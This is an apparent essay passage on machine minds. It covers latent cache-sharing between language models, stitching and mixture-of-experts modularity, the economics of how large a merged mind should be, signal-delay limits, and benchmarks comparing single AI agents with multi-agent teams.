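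Sharing a cache is faster than writing text because a cache can be sent all at once, while the model has to write each word before it can start the next. On one set of questions, the first Sharer took 1.3 seconds to write an average of 80 tokens, whereas combining the caches took 0.09 seconds.

The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute to the link, because the models that exchanged text had no extra training. Fu and colleagues ran two further comparisons using the first Sharer's training set-up. When they trained the Receiver alone on the same data, its average rose from 37.0% to 41.5%, nearly as high as with text. It rose to 46.4% with a second copy of the Receiver as the Sharer, and to 48.0% with a different model. So only about 1.5 of the 11 points depended on linking the Receiver to a different model. Most of the rest came from training and from giving the Receiver a second look at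 the question through its own cache. A fairer test would also train the Receiver to use text.

The Receiver also needs to keep its own cache. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with a translation of the Sharer's, average accuracy fell to 20.7%, much worse than with no link. Blending the two caches raised accuracy to 44.9%, and adding the switches for each layer raised it to 48.0%. Even then, a much weaker Sharer could cause a stronger Receiver to make errors, because a fast, faithful link transmits mistakes as readily as knowledge.

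### Copies that think together without words

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that works without a trained translator. Its agents run on the same language model with different instructions. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. In another, one agent combines the answers of agents with expertise in mathematics, science and programming.

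The agents also think without words. An ordinary model turns its final activity h into a token and then reads that token as its next input. In LatentMAS, the agent feeds the activity back as

e = hW,

where W is a table of numbers that converts activity from the last layer into the form the first layer expects. The researchers calculate W once from the model's existing weights. An agent repeats this for up to 80 steps and passes its whole cache to the next agent, which places it in front of its own. Only the last agent writes any text.

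Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS with five models of 3 to 14 billion weights on nine sets of problems in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. They compared it with a single model and with teams of the same agents that exchanged text. LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate, wrote 71 to 84% fewer tokens and finished 4 to 4.3 times as fast. But on one set of easy science questions, the version with 8 billion weights got 98.8% right, compared with 99.1% for the team that used text, though it used 490 tokens instead of 2,085.

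They also calculate that, under an assumption about how models represent concepts, one wordless step in that same model could hold as much as 377 tokens of text. The measured speed-up was only about fourfold. Part of the difference comes from work that a faster exchange cannot remove, such as reading the problem and writing the final answer. The calculation also counts everything the model's activity could encode, though the next agent may use little of it.

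Copies need so little translation because their identical weights encode information in the same way. This advantage fades as the copies learn different things, but probably not immediately. Fu and colleagues mention an earlier system, DroidSpeak, that reuses caches between models that share an origin but had separate final training. Unrelated models could reduce translation by using a common format, much as specialists do with a workspace. This format would function as a language even if it contained no words. With it, ten models would need 20 one-way translators instead of 90.

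### When a faster link helps

The time it takes to use a message is roughly

time to prepare it + size / bandwidth + delay + time to take it in.

More bandwidth reduces only the second term. Suppose a model has 32 layers and stores 2,000 numbers of 16 bits in each layer for every token. Its cache holds about a million bits per token, whereas picking one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes about 17 bits. The cache for a 170-token question holds 174 million bits. The table combines this size with the times that Fu and colleagues measured for writing a message and for blending two caches.

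| Link | Write and send text | Send and blend the cache |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million bits per second (home internet) | 1.31 seconds | 1.83 seconds |
| 400 billion bits per second (data centre) | 1.31 seconds | 0.09 seconds |

A faster link doesn't help the models that exchange text, because they spend nearly all their time writing, but it makes a large difference to those that exchange caches. Text is the better choice over a slow link, so Griffiths's distant space probe would probably keep sending something like sentences.

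Communication also has to take up a large share of the work for a better link to save much time. If two engineers spend six hours of the day thinking and two explaining things to each other, a perfect link saves them at most two hours. They may gain more if the link lets them divide the work differently or notice things neither would have thought to ask about, but the formula does not capture this gain in quality.

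Finally, the receiver has to be able to use the information it gets. Copies of a language model can do so immediately, and different models can after some training. A person might need months or years to learn the signals, and might still act on only about ten bits a second. The extra information could still be useful, because good decisions can depend on far more information than it takes to express them. For example, the corpus callosum may carry billions of bits a second in a person who types at ten bits a second, and cutting it does harm.

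People may also want machines to keep using words for reasons unrelated to performance. Xie and Alanwar argue that language belongs at a model's boundary and not in its internal workings, but they accept that a model is harder to audit once it stops thinking in language. Exchanges between models are also harder to audit when the models send caches instead of readable English, because a cache means little to anyone except the model that receives it.

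## Whether a mind can be divided into exchangeable parts

The uploads in Bostrom's scenario rent arithmetic from one firm and fluent speech from another. However fast the link is, this works only if the rented module fits the rest of the mind. Bostrom suggests that a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and that both might have to fit the executive module, which makes the decisions. Common standards would then be almost unworkable, and the most efficient bundle of modules would stay about the size of a human mind.

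A mind can have modules that are not exchangeable. Penalizing connections can divide a network into clusters, as in the experiments of Clune and colleagues, but a distinct cluster may still work only with the clusters it developed alongside. Similarly, the heart is a distinct organ, but surgeons still have to match donors to patients.

### When exchange pays

Exchangeable parts have the advantages of specialisation and reuse, while parts trained together can adjust to one another. Copying weakens the argument from reuse. If whole minds are as easy to copy as single modules, a firm can train either one once and sell it to everyone. Separate modules save training only when buyers want many different combinations. With ten versions each of a mathematics, a language and an executive module, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible minds. To supply them all, a firm would have to train 30 modules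 if it trained them separately, or 1,000 whole minds if it trained each mind's modules together.

Suppose that training takes 100 units of resources per module, or 300 for a fitted bundle of three. Separately trained parts need an adapter, which takes a units per combination, and they lose q units on every task because they fit imperfectly. If buyers want N combinations, and all the copies of each one do U tasks between them, separate parts are the better choice when

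3,000 + N(a + qU) < 300N.

The table uses a = 10 and q = 0.01. In the first row, the single combination needs only three modules.

| Combinations | Tasks per combination | Fitted bundles | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 300 | 410 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 14,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 | 113,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,013,000 |

With 1,000 combinations, fitted bundles are the better choice once each combination does more than 28,700 tasks. It therefore makes sense to fit bundles for popular combinations and assemble rare ones from parts. Parts could be worth using more often than this, because a firm that sells one kind of module to many buyers can afford to train it better, which offsets some of q, and because an owner can replace one part without retraining the others.

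If we ignore the work of finding, paying and checking a supplier, the answer depends on how much performance drops when the parts come from different sources, how much training the adapter needs, how many combinations people want and how much they use each one. Bostrom's worry about tailored modules is mainly about q, and researchers can measure something like q in artificial networks.

### Joining halves of separately trained networks

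Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, cut trained image-recognition networks in two and joined the lower layers of one to the upper layers of another. They left both halves as they were and trained only a simple layer, s, between them. If r is the lower half and A is the network that supplies the upper half, the stitching penalty is

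(lowest error that any s can achieve with r and the upper half of A) − (error of A on its own).

The connecting layer has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues also joined untrained lower layers to trained upper ones. The penalty was high, especially when the untrained part was large, so the connecting layer alone could not explain how well the joined trained networks performed.

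Swapping parts between networks of the same design that started from different random weights added at most about 3 percentage points of error. The increase was at most about 5 points when one network had learned from labelled pictures and the other had learned nearly everything without labels. A swap still needs some connecting layer, because without one it fails even between networks that differ only in the order of their neurons.

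Swapping layers could also improve a network. Lower layers from a network trained on 25,000 pictures raised the accuracy of one trained on 10,000. Layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but layers from a narrow network did not improve a wide one. A market in modules would depend on upgrades like these.

Later layers were harder to exchange. Bansal and colleagues trained one network only to tell animals from objects. About the first half of its layers could replace those of a network that had learned all ten categories, but the later layers depended more on the network's task, much as in the transfer experiments of Shuvaev and colleagues. Bostrom's mathematics, language and executive modules seem more like late layers than early ones.

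It is also unclear what a successful join proves. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image networks could work well together even when the sending layer came from much later in its network than the receiving layer did in its own. They suspect that the connecting layer finds some other signal that leads to similar answers, rather than recreating what the receiver normally gets. This is a problem for anyone who uses stitching to show that two networks think alike, but less so for someone buying a module, who mainly needs the combination to work. Even then, a signal that works on test pictures might fail on unfamiliar ones.

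Both halves in these experiments did the same job, mostly had the same architecture, and were joined at a single point, with signals passing in one direction. A mathematics module and a language module do different jobs and would have to exchange signals repeatedly.

### Experts around a shared core

Mixture-of-experts models come closer to this. In many layers of such a language model, several small networks called experts sit side by side. For each token x, a router gives every expert i a score, picks the few experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs:

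y = Σ wᵢMᵢ(x),

where Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and wᵢ is a weight based on its score.

The components called experts need not each have a subject. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a 2017 translation system with thousands of experts that started out alike and trained together. They came to specialise in what he calls "peculiar" aspects of grammar and meaning. This division of labour is real, and nobody designed it, but such an expert would be hard to sell to the owner of a different system.

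Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, gave each expert a subject by training it on separate data. They wanted organisations such as hospitals to be able to contribute to a model without handing over their records. The method has three steps:

1. The developers train a general model with 7 billion weights on public text.
2. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a new expert, which begins as a duplicate of the public one. The owner trains the new expert and its routing score on private data, and leaves the rest of the model frozen.
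3. The developers put all the new experts into one model beside the public expert, with no further training.

The new experts are not combined until the last step, but each has been trained to work with the same public expert. The developers can also tune the router afterwards on public text that resembles the private data.

The table shows results for a model with a public expert and experts in mathematics, programming and educational text. The average covers eight groups of tests.

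| Model | Average | Basic multiple choice | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 68.4 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics specialist alone | 42.5 | 63.8 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Programming specialist alone | 27.5 | 38.7 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| Merged, experts trained without the public one | 38.8 | 64.4 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| Merged, experts trained beside the public one | 46.7 | 71.1 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
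| The same, with router tuning | 47.8 | 71.0 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, equal computation, half the data | 46.3 | 68.0 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, double computation, all the data | 51.5 | 73.3 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

Bostrom was right that fit matters a lot. When merged, experts trained without the public expert gained only 1.9 points over the public model, while experts trained beside it gained 9.8. But the experts did not have to adjust to one another to get most of that gain. Adjusting to a common core was enough, and a standard can work for that.

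How much the experts still lost by training apart depends on what one holds equal. With the same amount of computation, separate training did slightly better than joint training, though a gap this small could be noise. With the same data and twice the computation, joint training was 3.7 points ahead of even the tuned version. Programming lost the most, and the merged model did worse at it than the programming specialist alone. (The 41% average improvement over the public model that Shi, Bhagia and colleagues report is also larger than the rise in their own averages, which is about 30% here and 24% in a version with eight experts.)

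These experts did have recognisable specialities. The router tended to send mathematics to the mathematics expert, and it also often used the public expert. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks. Going from four experts to eight only required adding four more.

The experts still worked together much more closely than a client and a contractor. The router mixed them anew for every token, with different combinations at different layers, and performance improved as the number of experts per token rose to four. When another language model instead chose a single specialist for each whole question, the average score was only about 40, and the method did well only when it chose the right specialist. A mind that hired its modules over a slow link would probably have to work in this cruder way, so Bostrom's high-bandwidth links may matter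 as much as his standards.

The parts are also large. The version with eight experts has 37 billion weights, so each added expert has more than 4 billion, over half the size of the original model. An added expert also cannot run without the shared core. Copies of one upload would share such a core from the start, unlike uploads of different people, so the exchange of parts would probably begin among copies and their descendants.

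A seller of modules might worry about giving away private memories along with the skill. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues tested this by giving a model the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and checking whether it could continue them almost word for word. The merged model did so for 0.7% of the documents, and the mathematics specialist alone for 1.6%. A model that had never seen the data did so for 0.1%, presumably because some texts are easy to guess. Apparently most of the skill can be transferred without the memories, but not quite all of it.

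### General models with tools

Narrow training can weaken a model's other abilities. The programming specialist in the table became much better at programming but lost almost 30 points on basic multiple-choice questions. The merged model avoided this loss by keeping the public expert.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues also compared the modular design with an ordinary general model. They started from a stronger public model and added experts in mathematics and programming. This version scored 52.8 on average. OLMo 2, a general model trained further from the same starting point with the same amount of computation, scored 49.8. However, the modular version needed 2.5 times as much computation to run, which may explain some of its lead.

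The leading AI systems of 2026 are mostly broad models that can call outside programs, such as calculators, search engines and tools that run code. Their success does not prove that breadth is better, since they also use far more data and computation than most specialised systems, but it does show which work is easy to hand over. A calculator receives a sum and returns a number, so it needs almost no fitting, and both a and q are close to zero. The general model still has to decide which sum to do and whether the result makes sense, which requires understanding the whole problem. Bostrom's arithmetic firm is therefore much more plausible than his executive module.

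### Many services or one agent

Drexler, an engineer, argues that general intelligence can come from a large collection of services, none of which has to be general. Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task within bounded time and resources. Translation, for example, may require a lot of knowledge of history and science, but the job ends when the text is finished.

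The best argument for dividing a mind into parts is that much knowledge already divides into subjects that can be learned separately. A chemical company, for example, needs organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Different people can learn these subjects in parallel because most of each subject does not depend on the others, and the manager who coordinates the work needs only a little of each. A single mind that did everything would still have to keep the subjects apart internally, so it would contain the same divisions in a form that is harder to inspect. Developers can test separate parts individually, compare rival versions and have some parts check the work of others.

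Drexler also suggests how the right part for a job could be found in a large collection. Tasks and services are placed in a shared space, with similar ones close together, and each request goes to a nearby service. Broad services cover large regions, and a service that builds new services fills the gaps more slowly. The FlexOlmo router works in a similar way. Each expert's position starts as the average of the positions of its training documents. Starting from random positions instead lowered the score from 45.8 to 44.4 in versions that were otherwise alike.

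His expectations about single systems have held up less well. He expected diminishing returns from stretching one system over the full range of human knowledge, and large language models have since covered much of that range. The company is also a convenient example, because finance and chemistry are subjects, whereas language, mathematical reasoning and decision-making are faculties that may all take part in one thought. We could accept the case for loosely connected subjects and still learn little from it about faculties, which are what Bostrom's uploads would trade.

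Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues for agents, which act on their own, over tools, which only give answers for people to act on. Part of the argument is economic. If human review takes half the time of each decision, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from better software to a factor of two. Human partners can also become a liability. Branwen says that by around 2007, human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games of "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams.

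The other part is about intelligence and bears more directly on modules. An agent can choose which part of its input to study, how long to think, which data to learn from and what to find out next. A module that takes whatever input it gets and returns one answer can make none of these choices. Such choices can save data. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear may need only a fraction of the patients of a fixed-size trial. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. By the same reasoning, loosening a limit can never lower the best attainable performance. The proof leaves out the fact that an owner has to train and run the extra abilities even when they go unused.

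The argument supports putting something in control of the parts more than it supports a mind without parts. Branwen lists being able to use outside software and databases as one of an agent's advantages, so an agent that directs thousands of Drexler's services would fit most of what both say about performance. They differ mainly over how much the system should decide for itself.

Branwen calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. This suggests that modules could learn their skills separately, and a controller could then adjust to them. Tuning the FlexOlmo router, a very simple controller, added only 1.1 points to the average score, so most of the adjustment between router and modules in that system had already happened. A controller pursuing a person's goals for years would have much more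 to learn about its modules, such as when to trust them, and would have to relearn some of it whenever a module was replaced.

### Taking a brain apart

Artificial networks are a favourable case, because engineers can design them for exchange. Bostrom's uploads begin as human brains, and nobody designed those.

In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Robin Hanson compares uploading to running an old program on a new computer through an emulator, which works even if nobody understands the program. He thinks uploading requires cheap computers, detailed brain scans and models of every kind of brain cell, all of which will probably exist within about a century.

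The mailing-list exchange *Critical take on The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) includes an analogy, apparently Hanson's, between the brain and dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago that survive only as machine instructions, without their source code. The programs all do similar work, yet it would be very hard to extract a clean, general financial program from them. If the brain is like this, uploads could stay human-like for a long time even though better designs existed, because nobody could reach those designs by editing a brain. According to a reply in the same exchange, uploads will not be much like today's software, so the analogy may mislead.

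Hanson, in *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, also doubts that the alternatives are clearly better. He argues that much of the human mind's apparent disadvantage comes from its hardware and would disappear once human-like and other software ran on the same machines. He thinks that today's software, compared with imagined new kinds, has weaknesses similar to the other ones usually held against human-like software: biases, unreliable memory, poor communication and a structure that is hard to understand or change. Human minds also fit existing languages, firms, laws and governments, and a new kind of mind would start without the benefit of that investment.

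When Hanson polled his Twitter followers in 2017, only about a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to familiar kinds. They mostly expected entirely new kinds to win. He concludes that they were relying on a general belief that many designs remain undiscovered. That is a fair criticism of anyone who is sure that human-type minds will lose, but a large unexplored space of designs is still a good reason for Bostrom's agnosticism.

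Readers of Hanson's post discussed a milder change, removing parts instead of exchanging them. One proposed an upload for a telephone help line that could recognise a caller's anger but would not care about insults. Whether this is possible depends on how far the brain's functions share circuits. If people recognise anger partly with the circuits that make them angry, removing those circuits would also make the upload worse at recognising anger. Another reader pointed out that cells in multicellular organisms still use much of the machinery that first evolved in single-celled ones, so joining a larger whole need not mean losing many features.

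Tangled code is mainly a problem for people who want to understand it, though, and engineers may be able to fit parts together without understanding them. Bansal and colleagues trained their connecting layers without having to work out what the units in either network stood for. Engineers could similarly use trial and error on copies of an upload, as Sotala suggested. They would need a reliable score, which is easy to get for image recognition but hard to get for good judgement, and each failed trial might leave a damaged person. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for an upload's executive functions. It hardly applies to arithmetic, since an upload can use a calculator without anyone editing its brain.

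## How large a single mind should be

Each person's mind is bounded by the skull. Once engineers can copy minds and join them by fast links, they can choose where one mind ends and the next begins. Bostrom says the most successful minds could be anything from single modules to vast colonies of them, but he gives no rule for choosing among these sizes. Economists have asked the same question about how large a firm should be, and Bostrom cites the best-known answer, by Ronald Coase.

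A single mind here means a set of parts that decide together and can use one another's memories without asking or bargaining. A company is not a single mind in this sense, because its employees have to explain things to one another and often want different things. There is no sharp line between the two, since parts can be more or less closely linked and can share more or fewer goals. The practical question is how many parts are worth integrating this closely.

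### The economics of boundaries

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why anyone runs a firm when markets can supply almost everything. His answer was that using a market takes effort, because buyers have to find sellers, learn prices and negotiate contracts. Managing the work inside a firm avoids much of this, but it gets harder as the firm grows. A firm therefore expands until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it outside. Suppose that buying any task costs t, and that organising the nth task inside costs i × n. The firm stops growing at

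n = t/i.

With t = 20 and i = 0.2, it does 100 tasks itself. If better management halves i, it does 200.

Fast links and common standards reduce the resources needed to run a large mind, but they also reduce the resources separate minds need to trade with each other. If both fall tenfold, the ratio t/i does not change. Minds should grow only if technology reduces the resources needed to work together inside a mind by a larger factor than those needed to trade between minds.

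In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1992) argue that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits specialisation before the size of the market does. Adam Smith had named market size as the limit, since a village, for example, cannot keep a heart surgeon busy. Some of the coordination cost comes from poor communication and some from conflicts of interest, as when one member of a team leaves the work to the others.

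Both ideas fit into a simple model. Suppose that a mind has n parts, each about as capable as a person, and that the output per part is

10√n − (m + k)(n − 1).

The term 10√n stands for the gains from specialising, which grow more slowly as parts are added. Each part also has to deal with n − 1 others. For each of them it pays m for communication and k for conflict, which includes the effort of checking that the other part isn't pursuing aims of its own. One more part stops being worthwhile where 5/√n = m + k, so the best size is

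n = 25/(m + k)²,

or one part if the formula gives less than that.

| Communication cost, m | Conflict cost, k | Best number of parts | Output per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 2 | 10.1 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 23 | 25.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 | 50.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 10,000 | about 500 |

The first row resembles the human case, where the best mind has one part. Reducing the burden of conflict by a factor of 100 barely increases the best size while communication is slow. Reducing the burden of communication by the same factor increases it more, but conflict then limits the mind to 23 parts. The best size grows rapidly only when both burdens fall. Reducing both by a factor of ten makes the best mind 100 times larger, and another factor of ten makes it 100 times larger again.

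The same model can include Coase's point about trade. If separate minds could get a share s of the gains by trading, merging would add only the rest, and the best size would become 25(1 − s)²/(m + k)². With the fourth row's values of m and k, trade that captured half of the gains would shrink the best mind from 100 parts to 25, and trade that captured 90% would shrink it to one part. Easy coordination could therefore lead to either huge minds or many small ones that trade, depending on how much of the benefit requires merging. Sotala and Valpola's economist and physicist, for example, could gain something from merging that they couldn't get by trading, because they don't know what to ask each other.

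The model also depends on how fast the costs grow, and it assumes that every part deals with every other. If the parts could work through a hierarchy, so that the cost for each part grew more slowly than √n, a bigger mind would always be better. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies similar reasoning about firms to teams of AI agents. It points out that comparing two designs that differ by one agent only requires measuring what the extra agent adds.

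### Merging and parting

Copying and fast links together could reduce both m and k, which leads some people to expect minds far larger than any person. They point out that no early kingdom took over the world, even though conquest brings land, which supports more soldiers, who can make further conquests. Their explanation is that rulers have to act through other people. A general may turn his army against the ruler, and tax collectors may keep some of the money. A mind that could send out a copy of itself, and constantly share thoughts with that copy, would face much less risk of either.

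Minds might then combine as single cells did when they formed animals. A bacterium has to do everything for itself, while a liver cell can leave movement, digestion and defence to other cells. People have to be generalists for much the same reason as bacteria, but the parts of a merged mind would not. The whole mind could therefore be far larger than a human one, while each part could be far narrower.

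The comparison with cells partly supports the argument. An animal's cells descend from a single egg and share nearly all their genes, which keeps conflict among them low. Copies of one mind would similarly begin with the same goals. But animals still need defences against cancer, in which cells multiply at the body's expense. Copies that work apart also learn different things, as the networks of Kwok and colleagues did, and their goals might diverge too.

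Empires are a weaker guide to how large a mind should be. Disloyalty was only one of their problems, and a ruler with perfectly loyal generals would still have had slow messengers and strong rivals. Trust between copies also makes it easy for them to cooperate as separate minds. A general who is a copy of the ruler may need only occasional instructions. Merging the two makes sense only if constant contact leads to better decisions than occasional contact, by enough to justify the resources the link uses.

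Minds might merge for one project and separate afterwards, much as the cells of some slime moulds live separately while food is plentiful and gather into a single body when it runs out. This is worthwhile if the project is long enough to make up for the output lost in joining and separating. If merging adds 5 units of output a day, and joining and separating together lose 50, the project must last more than ten days. Living brains linked through an exocortex might need months to learn each other's signals, so they would merge rarely. Copies of a language model can use each other's internal activity immediately, so they might merge for a few seconds.

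A different slime mould, *Physarum*, shows a problem with temporary mergers. An interview in Nautilus describes a small piece, separated from the main mass, that is near some food. It can rejoin the mass first and share the food, or eat first and keep everything. Game theory usually assumes a fixed number of players, but in this game the players can also split and merge. Minds that could leave a merger at will would be similarly tempted to leave just before a large reward arrived. They would need an agreement about how to share what they gain, and the resources needed to enforce it should be counted in k.

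### Signal delay

Constant contact is possible only over a limited distance. A brain is about 0.1 metres across, and a nerve signal travelling at 10 metres a second takes 10 milliseconds to cross it (the fastest fibres take about one). In that time, a signal in optical fibre covers about 2,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from Madrid to Berlin. A mind that thought at human speed could therefore spread over much of a continent with no more delay between its parts than such a signal has within a brain. A faster mind would have to be smaller:

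| Speed of thought compared with a person | Time allowed for a signal to cross | Greatest width, with optical fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 milliseconds | 2,000 km |
| 1,000 | 10 microseconds | 2 km |
| 1,000,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 2 m |

If one part has to ask a question and wait for the answer, these distances halve.

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures the problem with the ratio

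S = length / (signal speed × time per step),

which is the number of steps one part can take while it waits for a signal from the far end. For the human brain he puts S at about 1, using the faster nerve fibres and steps of one millisecond. For the microprocessors of the time it was between 0.001 and 0.01. He calculates that a human-like mind could extend about 30,000 kilometres before delays limited its speed. This is more generous than the table because he uses the speed of light in a vacuum, and because a human mind takes a tenth of a second or more to act as a whole.

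A mind too large for signals to cross in one cycle has to slow down or let its parts act semi-independently. The online essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, nearly that of the Earth, could keep all its parts in step at only about 25 cycles a second. The alternative is a hierarchy in which the parts within each small group stay in step, and the groups exchange results more slowly.

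Sandberg thinks human minds already work this way. Fast, low-level systems handle most of perception and movement, and slower systems made up of many such parts step in when necessary. People still experience themselves as one mind, despite the delays. He conjectures that hierarchies with more levels could keep much larger minds unified, because their top levels would be very slow but would seldom have to act. This seems plausible for routine work, which the lower levels can finish themselves. A hierarchy helps less when a decision depends on information from every part, because the top level has to wait for all of it. If the lower levels do nearly everything, the whole also begins to resemble a society with a slow government.

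One of Sandberg's imaginary computers, "Zeus", shows how far the separation could go. It is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, and its processors switch about once every picosecond, a trillionth of a second. A single node can be only 0.3 millimetres wide if its S is to stay at 1. Across the whole sphere, S is about 40 billion, so a node could take 40 billion steps before it received a signal from a distant one. At one step per second, that many steps would take more than a thousand years.

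Zeus would also consist almost entirely of wiring. Only 1% of each node's roughly 100 links are long, but the long links take up 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. Sandberg therefore puts the nodes in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface and fills the interior with connections, much like the human cortex and the fibres beneath it. The proportion of wiring rises with size because the number of nodes grows with the cube of the radius and the volume of the long links with its fourth power.

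Delay limits a mind's width much more than its number of parts, because a compact mind with 1,000 times as many parts is only about ten times as wide. Heat may then become the tighter limit. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a sphere that gives off as much heat per unit of volume as a human brain and cools only by radiating from its surface. Its radius could be at most about 2 kilometres, even if it glowed at 3,600 kelvin, the point at which molecular matter melts. Such a sphere has room for more than 20 trillion brains, yet light crosses it in about 13 microseconds, a delay that would barely matter at human speed.

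Slower hardware gives off less heat and so can be larger. For one hypothetical type of circuit, the essay calculates that running at 3% of full speed would reduce the heat by a factor of 1,000 and let the radius grow from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The largest group of parts that could stay synchronized would also grow, but only to about 32 times its original width. The whole system would therefore do more computing but be less unified, so the best design for maximizing computation would differ from the best design for a single coherent mind.

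### One AI agent or several

Researchers have compared single AI agents with teams of them on the same tasks. The largest comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, who tested nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, in 260 combinations of model, task and design. They compared one agent with four types of team:

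- Independent agents work separately, and the system simply puts their results together.
- Centralised teams have a coordinator that hands out the work and checks it.
- Decentralised teams debate among themselves until they agree.
- Hybrid teams have a coordinator and also let the members talk to one another.

Every design had the same tools and instructions. Kim and colleagues also tried to give each design the same total computation, so a single agent could take more steps than each member of a team. The table shows average success rates, with changes relative to the single agent.

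| Task | One agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
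| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

Using several agents made an average difference of −0.3% across all tasks and teams, so it was neither good nor bad in general. The results for software and command-line work are the least certain, because each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

The two extremes differ in whether parts of the task can be done independently. In financial analysis, one agent can study regulatory news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, without waiting for each other. Making an object in Minecraft requires steps that each depend on the last. A single agent that had to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished. A team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, and only the third member did any necessary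 work.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This was their most robust statistical result, and it suggests that teams become less useful as individual agents improve. The threshold is not strict, because the best team still helped a little with office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time. In the Minecraft task, the single agent already did well and the steps had to be done in a strict order, so we cannot tell from the average alone which of these hurt the teams' performance.

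The cost of coordination grew quickly. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The number of turns for n agents roughly followed

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

so for larger teams the turns per agent grow roughly as n^0.72. This is slower than the coordination cost in the model of unit size, but still faster than the √n that the model assumes for the benefits. There would then be a best size, and in a separate test on web research, teams using one of Google's weaker models did best with seven agents. The formula comes from averages over teams of at most four, however, and its forecast of 157 turns for ten agents is an extrapolation.

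It is also unclear whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues say that all designs used the same number of reasoning tokens, yet they report five times as many successes per thousand tokens for the single agent as for the hybrid team, although the two had almost equal success rates. These claims can't both be true if they refer to the same tokens. Some teams may therefore have used more computation than the single agent, which would make their losses worse and their gains less impressive.

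In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared one agent with five types of team, fixing the number of tokens that the models could use for thinking. The questions required several facts in succession, such as a person, then that person's birthplace, then something about the place. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the single agent averaged 29.0% and a team that worked through the steps in order averaged 36.4%. With 500 tokens, the single agent was slightly ahead, at 39.0% against 37.6%. At all larger budgets, the single agent was either the best design or statistically tied with the best.

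Their explanation comes from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has in view, and M the messages that a team derives from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more evidence about the answer than the material it summarises. In practice a single agent may overlook things in a long or confusing text, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team could then do better by filtering the material. The inequality also doesn't imply that the loss is large. If M were a complete copy of C, nothing would be lost, so the argument counts against narrow messages much more than against having several processors.

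Speed also depends on the structure of the task. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents programming projects with 20 subtasks, of which 18, ten or four were independent. Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from five agents to about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 respectively. The measured speed-ups followed this order, and teams gained almost nothing in the most sequential version. Even with 18 independent subtasks, two of the three models fell short of the limit, although the researchers had assigned the work in advance to keep coordination simple. When the agents chose their own subtasks, they also ran into conflicts over shared work and spent time on messages. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) cites further evidence that teams do worse when every member has to keep a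 consistent view of something shared, such as a software project.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had 1 to 32 agents build web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest with around eight agents. But total tokens rose with every increase in team size, and tokens per agent can fall simply because more agents share the same job. The result therefore does not show that teams of eight work best, or that eight agents produce more than one agent does with the same amount of computation. Wu and colleagues also propose sending most messages through a coordinator, which reduces the number of links much as a shared workspace does, but their version took longer to finish than the designs they compared it with.

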